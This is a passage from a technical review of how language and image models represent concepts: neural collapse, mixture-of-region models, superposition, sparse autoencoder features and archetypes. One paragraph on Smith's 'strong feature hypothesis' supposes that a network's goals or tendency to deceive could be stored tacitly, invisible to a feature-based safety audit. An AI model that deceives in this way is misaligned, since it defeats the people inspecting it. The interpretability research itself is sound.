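However, the training task gave every image exactly one label, and Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse did not carry over to test images, and that in several settings more collapse in training was associated with worse performance on new data. Normal training may also end before collapse occurs. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of shrinkage within classes in two image tasks and two text tasks within the standard number of training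 steps.

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, treated each possible next token as a class and listed four further obstacles to collapse in language models: there are more classes than dimensions, some tokens are much more common than others, the same context can precede different tokens, and training usually stops after a few passes through the data. They trained 230 small models on simple children's stories. Larger models and longer training reduced the spread within each class and brought closer agreement with the nearest-centroid rule. But equal spacing was impossible with 29,233 tokens and at most 1,024 dimensions, and the classifier's vectors did not line up with the centroids.

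Even in much larger models, activations within a category remain spread out. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, examined 14 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and divided the variance of their activations into three parts. In every model except GPT-2 XL, differences between contexts that precede the same token accounted for 79–91% of the total, differences between tokens in the same broad category for 4–13%, and differences between categories for 4–12%. Model size made no consistent difference. Abrahao argues that the spread within categories stores information about context. If the choice between two words in a category depends on context, the activations in that category can't all be the same, because the model would have no basis for choosing. Abrahao proves a minimum for this spread in the binary case and conjectures that it holds more generally.

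Abrahao also found a flaw in a common test for equal spacing. Once we subtract the mean from $K$ centroids, they add up to zero. If they also have equal lengths, the average cosine between pairs must be $-1/(K-1)$, however unevenly they are arranged. An average near this value therefore isn't evidence of equal spacing, and Abrahao withdrew earlier claims that relied on it. The flaw doesn't affect the original results for images, because Papyan and colleagues also checked that the individual angles became equal.

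Collapse can replace an earlier, different arrangement. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on 800 artificial inputs, each with one of two colours and one of four shapes. Every combination of colour and shape had its own label, so the labels didn't show that a red circle and a red square had anything in common. Early in training, inputs that shared more attributes had more similar activations. By the end, the activations in the largest models had moved towards eight separate clusters. Real language models develop differently. In the Pythia family, Abrahao found that the share of variance between categories peaked within the first thousand training steps and then fell, but partly recovered in four of the six model sizes.

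### Regions with room inside

All that variation within classes rules out a picture in which each concept is a single point. It is still compatible with exclusive regions, provided that position inside a region also carries information. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, built the strongest current version of this view with a statistical model called a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). It treats each activation $x$ as coming from one of $K$ regions:

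$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the region's centroid, the columns of $W_k$ are a few local directions, $z$ gives the activation's coordinates along them, and $\epsilon$ is noise. An activation is thus a centroid plus a local offset. A region about films might have one direction related to fantasy and another related to television, and neither direction has to be meaningful elsewhere in the space.

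Under this model, the points in each region form a cloud with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) density $\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)$. The matrix $C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$ describes how widely the cloud spreads in each direction, with $\Psi$ for the noise. To assign an activation, the researcher calculates each region's responsibility for it:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)}$$

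The weight $\pi_k$ is the expected share of all activations that come from region $k$ under the model. In the food example, if the fruit and vegetable clouds are equally common, round and centred on their prototypes, with a standard deviation of 2, the tomato's responsibility is 95% for vegetable and 5% for fruit.

Shafran and colleagues fitted 12 of these mixtures to two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, at two layers in each. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations, using roughly 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions with ten local directions per region. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", while others covered broad themes such as film genres. Concepts often spanned several regions. Happiness and surprise, for example, had separate regions in a neighbourhood about emotions. Of 670 regions tested, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their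 three nearest neighbours.

To compare mixtures with SAEs, the team broke activations into parts and judged which parts made sense in context. The interpretable parts' share of the total length of all the parts averaged 0.96 for mixtures and 0.29 for SAEs. The two scores came from different procedures, however. A mixture has only two parts to judge, a centroid and an offset. Graduate students judged the offset by whether it placed the activation among similar examples, while a language model compared each of the many SAE features with a ready-made description. The largest mixtures had lower reconstruction error than the SAEs at only two of the four layers, and higher error at the other two.

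### What the regions can control

A description can make sense to people and still have little to do with what the network uses. Shafran and colleagues therefore tested whether they could change a model's answers by intervening on selected parts of its activations. The target was a fact about an entity, such as its continent, in the RAVEL tasks, and the position of the correct answer in the multiple-choice task. The table gives accuracy in per cent. DAS (distributed alignment search) is a leading method that learns from labelled examples which part of the space to change.

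| Model and task | SAE | MFA | MFA, centroids only | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | – | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | – | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | – | 64.1 |
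| Llama, multiple choice | 65.6 | 70.5 | – | 91.7 |

The mixtures beat the SAEs on every task, but they had an advantage. The team fitted small mixtures to each benchmark's own training data (25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for multiple choice), while the SAEs were trained on general text.

Using only the centroids made almost no difference on RAVEL, so the region alone was enough to change which continent, language or country the model gave for an entity. On multiple choice, the score fell from 80 to 39. This drop makes sense if regions mostly track a text's topic, because a question's topic doesn't determine the position of the correct answer.

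A further control weakens the RAVEL result as evidence for regions. A single factor analyzer, which has one centroid and one set of directions for the whole space, matched the mixture on RAVEL. A partition was therefore sufficient but not necessary for these tasks. On multiple choice, the single analyzer reached only about 35% in both models, which suggests that local directions matter there. But it also had far fewer directions in total, which may explain some of the gap.

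The team then steered the models by moving activations part of the way to a centroid, and scored the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept. On Gemma, the median score was roughly double that of SAE features. On Llama, it was about a third higher overall, despite weak results at the earlier layer. ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from labelled examples, did better than centroid steering, as did telling the model in the prompt what it was going to discuss.

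When the team instead added the centroid to the activation as though it were a direction, the average score on a test set fell from 0.24 to 0.12. The centroid apparently works as a location, as a region-based account predicts, but a prototype is also a location. The team never pushed activations past the centroid, where the prototype account predicts a weaker effect.

### The counting objection

Suppose a network needs to keep track of 30 independent yes-or-no properties of a text, such as whether it is in French, whether it is polite and whether it mentions a price. With overlapping sets, it needs 30 categories. A partition that records the same information needs a cell for every combination, which comes to

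$$2^{30} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824.$$

Even the largest mixtures, with about 32,000 regions, could not give each combination of 15 such properties its own region. Training could not fill a billion regions either. With 100 million activations, more than nine in ten regions would receive no examples, so the researcher could not calculate their centroids.

Real properties aren't independent, and many combinations never occur, so the true number is smaller, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact figure. Someone who has learned to recognise French, politeness and prices separately can recognise a polite French price list without having seen one. This isn't possible with a list of unrelated cells.

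In a space with at least 30 dimensions, a ReLU network with 30 units can produce a cell for each of the roughly one billion combinations of units being on or off, without storing any cell separately. A defender of crisp partitions could count this in their favor, but the short description of the partition is the list of 30 units, and the sets of inputs that turn on each unit overlap. Ma and Wolfinger's unions of cells can also overlap, as "pet" and "mammal" do when they share the cell for "cat".

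Mixtures offer a more promising reply because the region could record a text's general topic while the offset records its other properties. If each of the ten local directions recorded one yes-or-no property by its sign, every region could distinguish 1,024 combinations, and about a million regions would cover all 30 properties. If a few properties determined the region and each direction carried several of the others, as happens in superposition, far fewer regions would be enough. The multiple-choice result suggests that offsets carry information of this kind.

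This reply is compatible with crisp regions, but not with the claim that everything is a partition. The properties in the offset can vary independently, so within each region they behave like overlapping sets, or like graded quantities if their strength matters. And if politeness matters in every region, the model has to learn it separately in each one, whereas a single direction could represent it across the whole space.

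### Soft assignment and centroids

A mixture assumes that every activation came from exactly one region. A responsibility is the probability that it came from a particular region, not a graded degree of membership, although it can take any value from 0 to 1. Responsibilities must therefore add up to 1, whereas degrees of membership need not. In the food example, plain water, at (0, 1), gets 82% for vegetable even though it is far from both centroids. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation, that an activation unlike anything in the training data may go to the nearest region even if no region fits it well.

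By this standard a mixture is still a partition, but with uncertainty about which cell a point belongs to. If we always choose the most probable region, as the team did in the RAVEL and multiple-choice tests, the uncertainty disappears. But the cells need not be convex. Each region has its own spread, so the squared terms do not cancel as they do in a Voronoi diagram, and the borders can curve. A narrow region can sit inside a broad one, leaving a hole in it. Non-convex cells would fail Gärdenfors's test for natural concepts.

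The centroids don't settle whether membership is graded either. A region's density falls with distance from its centre, but density measures how common an activation is, and a rare activation can still be a full member of the region. The mixture is also a model that researchers fit to the stored code from outside the network. Ma and Wolfinger object that its regions are only clusters found in data, whereas theirs follow exactly from the network's weights.

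A mixture model would divide even a continuous cloud of activations into as many regions as the researcher chose, so finding regions is weak evidence that the network has them. Reconstruction error kept falling as the number of regions rose, but steering did not consistently improve between 1,000 and 32,000 regions. Themes continued across neighbouring regions. If the network had crisp regions at this scale, we would expect a particular number of regions to fit distinctly better than other numbers, and few activations to lie between regions.

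## The case for overlapping sets

The counting objection to partitions is also an argument for overlapping sets. With a separate yes-or-no category for each property, a network can handle combinations it wasn't trained on. But it computes only one activation, a list of numbers, per token at each layer, so if it tracks many properties at once, that list has to represent them all without mixing them up.

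### Properties as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks do this by addition. Each property has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions for the properties that are present:

$$h = \sum_i x_i\, a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction for property $i$, and $x_i$ is the property's strength on this input, which is zero if the property is absent. Early support came from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gave roughly the list for "queen".

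*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to expect this format. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a property in one step if the property lies along a direction. What the network learns about that direction may also carry over to every input with the property, including unfamiliar combinations of properties. And weighted sums don't make properties mutually exclusive, as the cells of a partition are.

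Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, pointed out that the hypothesis makes two claims, and that one can hold without the other. Linear representation means that activations are sums like the one above. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each strength from the sum. The probe for a property need not point in the direction that the property adds to the activation. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to an activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). These directions are far from perpendicular, and a happy cat has the activation (1.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) still recovers the correct strength for "cat", 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, because the probe is perpendicular to the "happy" direction.

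The reading direction matters more for the overlapping-sets view. A threshold on the probe's reading splits the space along a flat border, and the set is the side above the threshold. SAEs also keep the two directions separate, as the encoder's pattern $e_i$ and the decoder's direction $d_i$.

### More properties than dimensions

A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions. To find out whether a network could store more properties than that, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data. Each input $x$ was a list of $n$ numbers, one per property. A property was absent (zero) with a fixed probability, and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then rebuild it:

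$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^\top h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction for property $i$. Training penalised squared error and weighted errors on some properties more heavily than others.

When the network had two dimensions for five properties, how many it stored depended on how often the properties occurred. When they were always present, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the two properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon.

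The smallest case, with two properties in one dimension, shows why rarity helps. The network stores the first property as a positive value and the second as a negative one, so $h = x_1 - x_2$, and rebuilds them as $\max(0, h)$ and $\max(0, -h)$. If only the first is present, at 0.8, the network rebuilds (0.8, 0) exactly. If only the second is present, at 0.6, it rebuilds (0, 0.6). If both are present at those values, $h$ is 0.2 and the network rebuilds (0.2, 0) instead of (0.8, 0.6). When each property occurs independently in 10% of inputs, both occur together in only 1%, so the network is right 99% of the time. When each occurs in 90%, it is wrong on 81% of inputs. The ReLU is essential, because without it the first example would come out as (0.8, −0.8). Purely linear networks never gained from storing extra properties.

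Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important properties and 30 dimensions, and measured what share of a dimension each property had to itself:

$$\frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is column $i$ of $W$, and the sum runs over all the properties, including $i$ itself. The shares clustered at a few fractions, each matching a shape: 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. The directions spread out much like electric charges repelling one another on a sphere. Properties that tended to occur together got perpendicular directions where possible, while those that never occurred together tended to get opposite ones. A network that stores overlapping sets can therefore still treat some pairs of categories as mutually exclusive.

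Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks, and suspected that the neat shapes were partly a quirk of the toy model. They had also put the properties into the data themselves. Their experiments prove that a network can hold more overlapping properties than it has dimensions, but not that the contents of a language model are properties of this kind. Many neurons in real networks respond to several unrelated things, which is a reason to suspect superposition there, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Lecomte and colleagues showed such neurons can also arise by accident, from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activity.

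### How much interference a reading can tolerate

If directions aren't perpendicular, reading one property picks up traces of the others. For properties with directions of length 1, reading along $a_i$ gives

$$a_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} x_j\, (a_i \cdot a_j)$$

and everything after $x_i$ is interference. Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, gives its typical size for random directions. The cosine of the angle between two of them is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which in 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, or 0.016. The unwanted terms vary in sign and partly cancel, so $k$ active properties of strength 1 produce noise of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. For 50 active properties, this is

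$$\sqrt{50/4096} \approx 0.11.$$

Suppose a property counts as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. An absent property is then counted as present only if the noise reaches about 4.5 times its typical size. If the noise follows a bell curve, this happens about three times in a million, so a network with a million stored properties would add about three false ones to the 50 real ones. With 500 properties present instead of 50, the typical noise rises to 0.35, and about 76,000 absent properties would be counted as present. The number of properties present at once therefore limits a network much more than the number stored.

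These are averages for random directions. If the overlaps with 50 active properties were all 1/64 and had the same sign, they would add up to 0.78 and push an absent property over the threshold. Garg and colleagues showed that a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough to rule this out for every combination of at most $k$ active properties out of $m$ stored. If every overlap is smaller than $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ of them can't add up to more than $\varepsilon$, and high-dimensional spaces contain a huge number of directions with overlaps that small. The number of dimensions needed roughly quadruples when the number of active properties doubles, but barely changes when the number of stored properties doubles.

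Garg and colleagues also proved that linear reading can't do much better than this, although a more elaborate method needs only about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions. Their lower limit for linear reading holds even when properties are simply on or off and the probe only has to distinguish the two. Not representing strengths would therefore save a network little space, so the need to save space gives little reason to expect on-off properties.

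### From a direction to a set of inputs

Researchers interpret an SAE feature by collecting the inputs that activate it, usually the ones that activate it most strongly, and describing what they have in common, because nobody can tell what the feature means from its direction alone. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that the interpretation therefore rests in practice on a set of examples and not on a vector. They build on this observation a theory in which a human concept is its extension (the set of inputs it applies to), an SAE feature is the set of inputs that activate it, and an SAE has learned a concept to the extent that the two sets match.

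A feature or neuron that seems to mix several concepts may represent just one. The image classifier InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Nick Cammarata has argued that it detects a single shape that the two share. If he is right, the neuron responds to a coherent set of inputs that English has no word for, and it looks like a mixture only if we sort those inputs into cats and cars.

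In the most common kind of SAE, a feature's set is everything on one side of a flat border. Zhang and colleagues also consider groups of features, which they call units. A unit's set contains the inputs on which all its features are active, so it is the overlap of those features' sets.

### Detection, separation and approximation

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three standards for saying that an SAE has learned a concept. The six foods from the exemplar example, scored for sweetness and savoury use, can illustrate them: mango (10, 0), apple (9, 1), plantain (5, 5), spinach (1, 8), cabbage (2, 8) and carrot (3, 8). Suppose an SAE has two features, one active when sweetness is below 7 and the other when savoury use is below 7.

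**Detection** requires only that the feature or unit be active on all of the concept's members. The low-sweetness feature detects vegetables because it is active on spinach, cabbage and carrot, even though it is also active on plantain. **Separation** also requires the feature or unit to be inactive on everything else in the data. The low-savoury feature separates fruit because it is active on mango, apple and plantain and on no other food in the list. **Approximation** extends the test to parts of the space where the data have no examples. The low-savoury feature approximates fruit poorly there, since it is also active on plain water at (0, 1). The error is the total probability, under a distribution the researcher chooses over the space, of the points that the concept and the unit classify differently.

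The geometry of a concept determines which standards it can meet. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex region that contains it, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins. Write $C$ for the concept and $D$ for the rest of the data. Zhang and colleagues proved that a single feature can separate $C$ if and only if

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing$$

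where the bar means that the region includes its edge. In words, the two rubber bands must not touch. A unit with several features can separate $C$ if and only if

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing.$$

This condition is easier to meet, because only the concept needs a rubber band, and no other data point may lie inside it.

Plantain lies exactly on the line from cabbage to mango, so it is inside the convex hull of the other five foods, and no single feature can pick it out. Each of the two features responds to a mixed group of foods, but together they can pick out plantain because it is the only food that activates both.

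If the concept "people often eat it raw" covers every food in the list except plantain, no unit can separate it, however many features the unit has, because any convex region that contains cabbage and mango also contains plantain. The limitation comes from combining features only with "and". A rule that allowed "not both" would pick out the raw foods.

High-dimensional spaces make the conditions easier to satisfy. In 4,096 dimensions, one flat border can divide 4,097 points in general position into any two groups, so the conditions rule out little unless the dataset has more points than that.

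Approximation requires the concept itself to be convex, apart from differences with zero probability. If it is also smooth, the error from using $m$ flat borders shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-2/(r-1)}$, where $r$ is the number of dimensions the concept occupies. Doubling the number of features cuts this bound to a quarter in two dimensions, but halving it in eleven dimensions takes 32 times as many features. All of these results concern what a suitably chosen SAE could represent, not what training will find.

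Zhang and colleagues tested combinations of features on ten image classes and five levels of star rating in Yelp reviews. They scored each match with F1, which equals 1 when two sets coincide and falls when either contains members that the other lacks. For tench, a kind of fish, the score rose from 0.45 with one feature to 0.77 with five. With ordinary SAEs, 13 of the 15 concepts scored highest with several features. When the team left tench out of training, combinations of features learned from other classes still picked out some tench images, as one would expect if the features are reusable parts.

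Top-K SAEs behaved differently. They keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features on each input and set the others to zero, so a feature can have a positive score and still be set to zero because other features scored higher. Across both types of SAE, 12 of the 15 concepts got their best score from a single Top-K feature, perhaps because competing features supplied the extra borders. But independent yes-or-no categories shouldn't switch one another off. A researcher who finds competition among Top-K features can't assume that it comes from the network, because the Top-K rule itself creates competition.

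### Concept lattices

We can also work out which groups of foods the two features can describe. Mango activates only the low-savoury feature, which apple and plantain also activate, so the features can't describe mango more narrowly than "fruit". Plantain is the only food that activates both features, so they can describe it on its own.

Zhang and colleagues use a branch of mathematics called formal concept analysis to make this systematic. Let $f(C)$ be all the features that are active on every member of $C$, and let $g(M)$ be all the inputs that activate every feature in $M$. Then

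$$C \subseteq g(M) \iff M \subseteq f(C).$$

Applying $f$ and then $g$ gives $g(f(C))$, the smallest describable group that contains $C$. The describable groups form a lattice, which means that any two of them have a largest group contained in both and a smallest group containing both. The example has four describable groups: all six foods, the four with low sweetness, the three with low savoury use, and plantain alone. Plantain belongs to both the low-sweetness group and the low-savoury-use group, and neither of these contains the other. A lattice can place plantain under both groups, whereas a tree of categories would have to choose one.

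### Letters and word lists in Gemma

Zhang and colleagues then applied the theory to 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. The inputs were the 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, and the first human concepts they tried were the 26 initial letters. Like oddness, starting with *b* is all or nothing, so a poor match can't be due to a vague human category. The model's activations also encoded the first letter, since a linear probe on them identified it with 96% accuracy.

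Hardly any feature is active on every member of a concept, so the team relaxed the standard. For each letter, they took the feature that was active on the fewest tokens while still covering at least 70% of those starting with the letter. They counted a match if at least 70% of the tokens the feature was active on also started with that letter. Only 5% of the 936 combinations of SAE and letter passed, and the figure was the same when they chose the feature with the best F1 instead. In 55% of cases, the chosen feature covered nearly all of the letter's tokens but was active on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. For example, one feature for *b* was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second position, so the SAEs' category was closer to "this letter near the start", although no simple description fitted it well.

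The team then extended the analysis to 1,628 concepts, including prefixes and word lists such as weekdays. Many of these concepts nest, as the prefix *st* does inside *s*. Across the SAEs there were 58,104 nested pairs, and in only 0.8% did the smaller concept's feature lie strictly inside the larger one's. In 39% both concepts had the same feature or two nearly identical ones, in 29% neither feature contained the other, and in 30% the larger concept had no suitable feature. For example, one SAE put *tw* under its feature for *w* and not under its feature for *t*. Random subsets of a letter, matched in size to the prefixes, failed to nest only 1.4% of the time, compared with 27% for real prefixes, so the method alone doesn't explain the failures.

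The team also matched each concept to its feature, then matched that feature to the smallest human concept that covers most of it. The second match was the original concept for only 0.3% of concepts.

Starting from the features gave better results. For each feature, the team looked for the smallest other feature that contained at least 70% of its tokens, which they call its upper neuron. A language model wrote a rule for each, and the team checked on new tokens whether one described a broader category that included the other. Features for Reuters and CNN, for instance, lay under one for news media. When the upper neuron was active on fewer than 1% of tokens, 70% of pairs passed, though the team tested only 40. When it was active on more than 10%, which was the case for 87% of the features that had an upper neuron, 3% passed.

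Some overlaps between features were also meaningful. The team examined 120 pairs of features that were active together much more often than by chance, and a short rule described the overlap well in 31% of them. In one pair, one feature responded to forms of the word "add" and the other to verbs for arranging and sorting. Their overlap consisted of verbs such as "insert", "attach" and "delete", and the rule for it scored an F1 of 0.94.

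The SAEs' categories therefore overlap, and some of the overlaps have their own meaning, but the categories rarely match human ones or preserve human hierarchies. The contrast between the two directions is partly an effect of the method, because a language model can describe almost any group of tokens, whereas an SAE is limited to the features it has. Isolated tokens also provide little information beyond spelling and word meaning. The 5% figure reflects the dictionaries more than Gemma, because a simple probe could read the first letter from Gemma's activations.

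### What a set leaves out

Zhang and colleagues turn a feature into a set by checking only whether its value is above zero. But an SAE feature also has a strength, and the SAE can't rebuild the activation without it. Elhage and colleagues' toy properties had strengths too. If later layers respond differently to a weak "angry" feature than to a strong one, a list of the active features omits information the network uses.

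Activation strength also makes the set harder to identify. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, described features in small language models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. On the inputs that activated them most strongly, many seemed to have a more specific role. Someone who reads only those inputs will describe a narrower category than the one the feature responds to. As with the tomato's graded memberships, each threshold gives a different set, and the SAE's formula doesn't show that zero is the threshold that matters for the network's computation.

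A defender of sets can reply that a feature's strength might measure how much of a text is about cats, or how confident the network is that it is about cats, rather than degree of membership. "About cats" would then still be a yes-or-no matter. Strength alone doesn't support prototypes either, because it doesn't peak at a typical example and decline with distance from it. Steering could help to settle the question. If the output changes only when the feature's strength crosses a threshold, the network is using the feature as a set.

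### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, worried more broadly about treating a network as a collection of such properties. He distinguished a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store some or many features as directions, from a strong form, that they store all or nearly all features this way. He thought there was good evidence for the weak form, but that finding more examples did little to establish the strong one. Researchers often also assume that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand without knowing the rest of the network. If this assumption and the strong form were both true, a long enough list of features would completely describe a model, and engineers could check its safety by going through the list.

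Smith doubted that the world divides into simple concepts for such a catalogue to list. Both "dog" and "greyhound" seem simple, and it isn't obvious whether a network should have one feature, two, or one with variations. A larger dictionary may also memorise combinations. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, it has six features, but an SAE with spare capacity could learn nine, one for each coloured shape. Other features might have no meaning in terms of the input. A program that repeats a step needs a counter, and nobody could identify the counter from the texts that activate it.

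His deeper objection was that a system can represent something tacitly, without storing it anywhere as a separate item, an idea he took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. When the chess program AlphaZero chooses one move over another after a long search, the choice results from the whole search, and the reason for it may not be stored anywhere in the program. Bacteria behave as though they were trying to leave many descendants, but nothing in them represents that goal. If a network's goals or its tendency to deceive were tacit in this way, a complete list of its features would not include them.

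In the comments, one reader pointed out that existing methods might not be able to distinguish a network that violates the strong hypothesis from one that obeys it with features nobody can interpret. Smith agreed that whether the hypothesis holds and whether the features are interpretable are separate questions. Another reader argued that we should expect directions wherever a layer both combines properties and has to make decisions about them, because a flat decision boundary always has a direction perpendicular to it. Smith replied that experiments would have to settle this. The strong form seemed to him to predict that SAEs should converge on one fixed set of features as they get wider or better tuned, but he knew of no evidence of this, even in toy models.

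In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 entries had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variation, the shared portion was usually about 1% and never more than 15%.

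This is good evidence that many features are stable, and it weakens Smith's objection about convergence. It doesn't establish the strong form, because a feature can be stable without being part of a complete catalogue, and the experiment could not have detected tacit knowledge. Peng and colleagues have also not yet repeated the experiment on the intermediate activations of a model that generates text.

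They also proved a theorem that bears on the worry about memorised combinations. If activations are sums of a few properties from a fixed list, no other dictionary that fits them exactly can use fewer entries per input, and any dictionary with fewer entries in total must sometimes use at least twice as many per input. But this proves that a network has one correct list of properties only if those properties come in degrees and their strengths vary freely relative to one another. If "red" and "circle" are simply on or off, every red circle has the same activation, and Smith's nine-entry dictionary fits perfectly with one entry per input, where the six-entry dictionary needs two. If the strengths vary, a strong red with a weak circle points in a different direction from a weak red with a strong circle. No single "red circle" entry can fit both, so the combined dictionary fails.

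## The case for graded prototypes

On the prototype view, a concept is a place in activation space. An activation can be near that place, far from it or past it, whereas if a property is a direction, an activation can always have more of it. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) developed the prototype view for DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained on a huge collection of unlabelled pictures. Its version builds on archetypes, extreme examples that can be mixed to produce other cases.

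### Archetypes and mixtures

The idea comes from a statistical method called archetypal analysis. As *Pattern-Guided Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, it looks for a few archetypes whose weighted averages can reproduce the data. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Each archetype must also be a weighted average of data points, which keeps it realistic. In the food example, mango (10, 0) and cabbage (2, 8) could be the archetypes. The tomato is then 25% mango and 75% cabbage:

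$$0.25\,(10, 0) + 0.75\,(2, 8) = (4, 6)$$

The fruit prototype at (8, 2) is an average fruit, whereas mango, at (10, 0), is an extreme one. As steering moves the tomato towards the fruits, membership based on the central prototype peaks at (8, 2), but the weight on mango keeps rising until (10, 0). Archetypes are therefore more like Barsalou's ideals than like average examples. However, an archetype is still a location, so steering can overshoot it, and beyond (10, 0) no mixture of mango and cabbage matches the activation.

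Images vary in several ways at once, so Fel and colleagues sort archetypes into groups called tiles. Their Minkowski representation hypothesis is that an activation $x$ is a sum of weighted averages, one from each of a few tiles:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S}\,\sum_{j \in T_i} z_j\, a_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j \in T_i} z_j = 1 \;\text{ for each } i \in S$$

Here $a_j$ is an archetype, $z_j$ is its weight, $T_i$ is a tile and $S$ is the small set of tiles in use. For an image patch showing a rabbit, one tile might supply a mixture of animals that is mostly rabbit, another a position between left and right, and a third a depth between foreground and background. The activation is the sum of the three. The hypothesis is named after the Minkowski sum of two regions, which contains every sum of a point in one and a point in the other.

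Archetypes in the same tile compete because their weights add up to 1, so an activation that is 80% rabbit can be at most 20% cat. Different tiles are independent, so being a rabbit doesn't limit how brown or how close something can be. Independence avoids the counting objection to partitions, since 30 independent properties need only 30 tiles with two archetypes each. But competition makes the weights an imperfect measure of membership. If the animal tile is in use, its weights must add up to 1 even for an animal that resembles none of the tile's archetypes.

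### What attention computes

Fel and colleagues' main theoretical argument is that transformers already compute sums of this kind. Transformers pass information between tokens through attention, which several units called heads carry out in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, all of which are vectors. To update a token with query $q$, the head compares $q$ with the key $k_j$ of each token $j$ and converts the results into weights:

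$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{q \cdot k_l/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ is usually the square root of the number of dimensions in a key. The head then outputs $y = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is token $j$'s value.

The exponentials are positive, and dividing by their total makes the weights add up to 1. The output is therefore a weighted average of the values and lies inside their convex hull. The layer then multiplies the output by a matrix $W$. Since $Wy = \sum_j \alpha_j (W v_j)$, this moves the corners of the hull but does not change the weights. The layer adds up the results from all its heads, and the sum has the form that the hypothesis requires, with one tile per head and the transformed values as archetypes.

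A head can make a nearly crisp choice or blend many tokens. DINOv2 processes 261 tokens per image. If one token's score, after division by $\tau$, is 10 higher than each of the others, that token gets 98.8% of the weight and the output lies almost exactly at a corner. If the difference is 5, the token gets 36%.

This algebra holds for every transformer, including an untrained one, so it isn't evidence that training produced archetypes. The values also come from the tokens of the current image, so the corners move from one image to the next, whereas a rabbit archetype would have to stay in the same place. A head's output always lies inside the hull, but Fel and colleagues' proof that it can reach every point there assumes that the head can produce any set of weights. The version of DINOv2 they studied doesn't satisfy this assumption, because a query with 64 dimensions can't set 261 weights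 independently. Later steps may not preserve weighted averages, because transformers also rescale activations and pass them through nonlinear units.

### Evidence from DINOv2

Fel and colleagues began with an SAE whose dictionary had 32,000 entries, eight of which were active on each token. It accounted for more than 88% of the variance in DINOv2's activations. Some of their findings didn't fit the view that networks represent rare properties as nearly perpendicular directions. Three entries were active throughout the dataset and tracked whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Entries also overlapped more than random directions would, but the team had required every entry to lie in the convex hull of real activations, which may explain part of the overlap. Some entries formed opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks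 also put properties that never occurred together in opposite directions, so these pairs aren't evidence against the view that concepts are directions.

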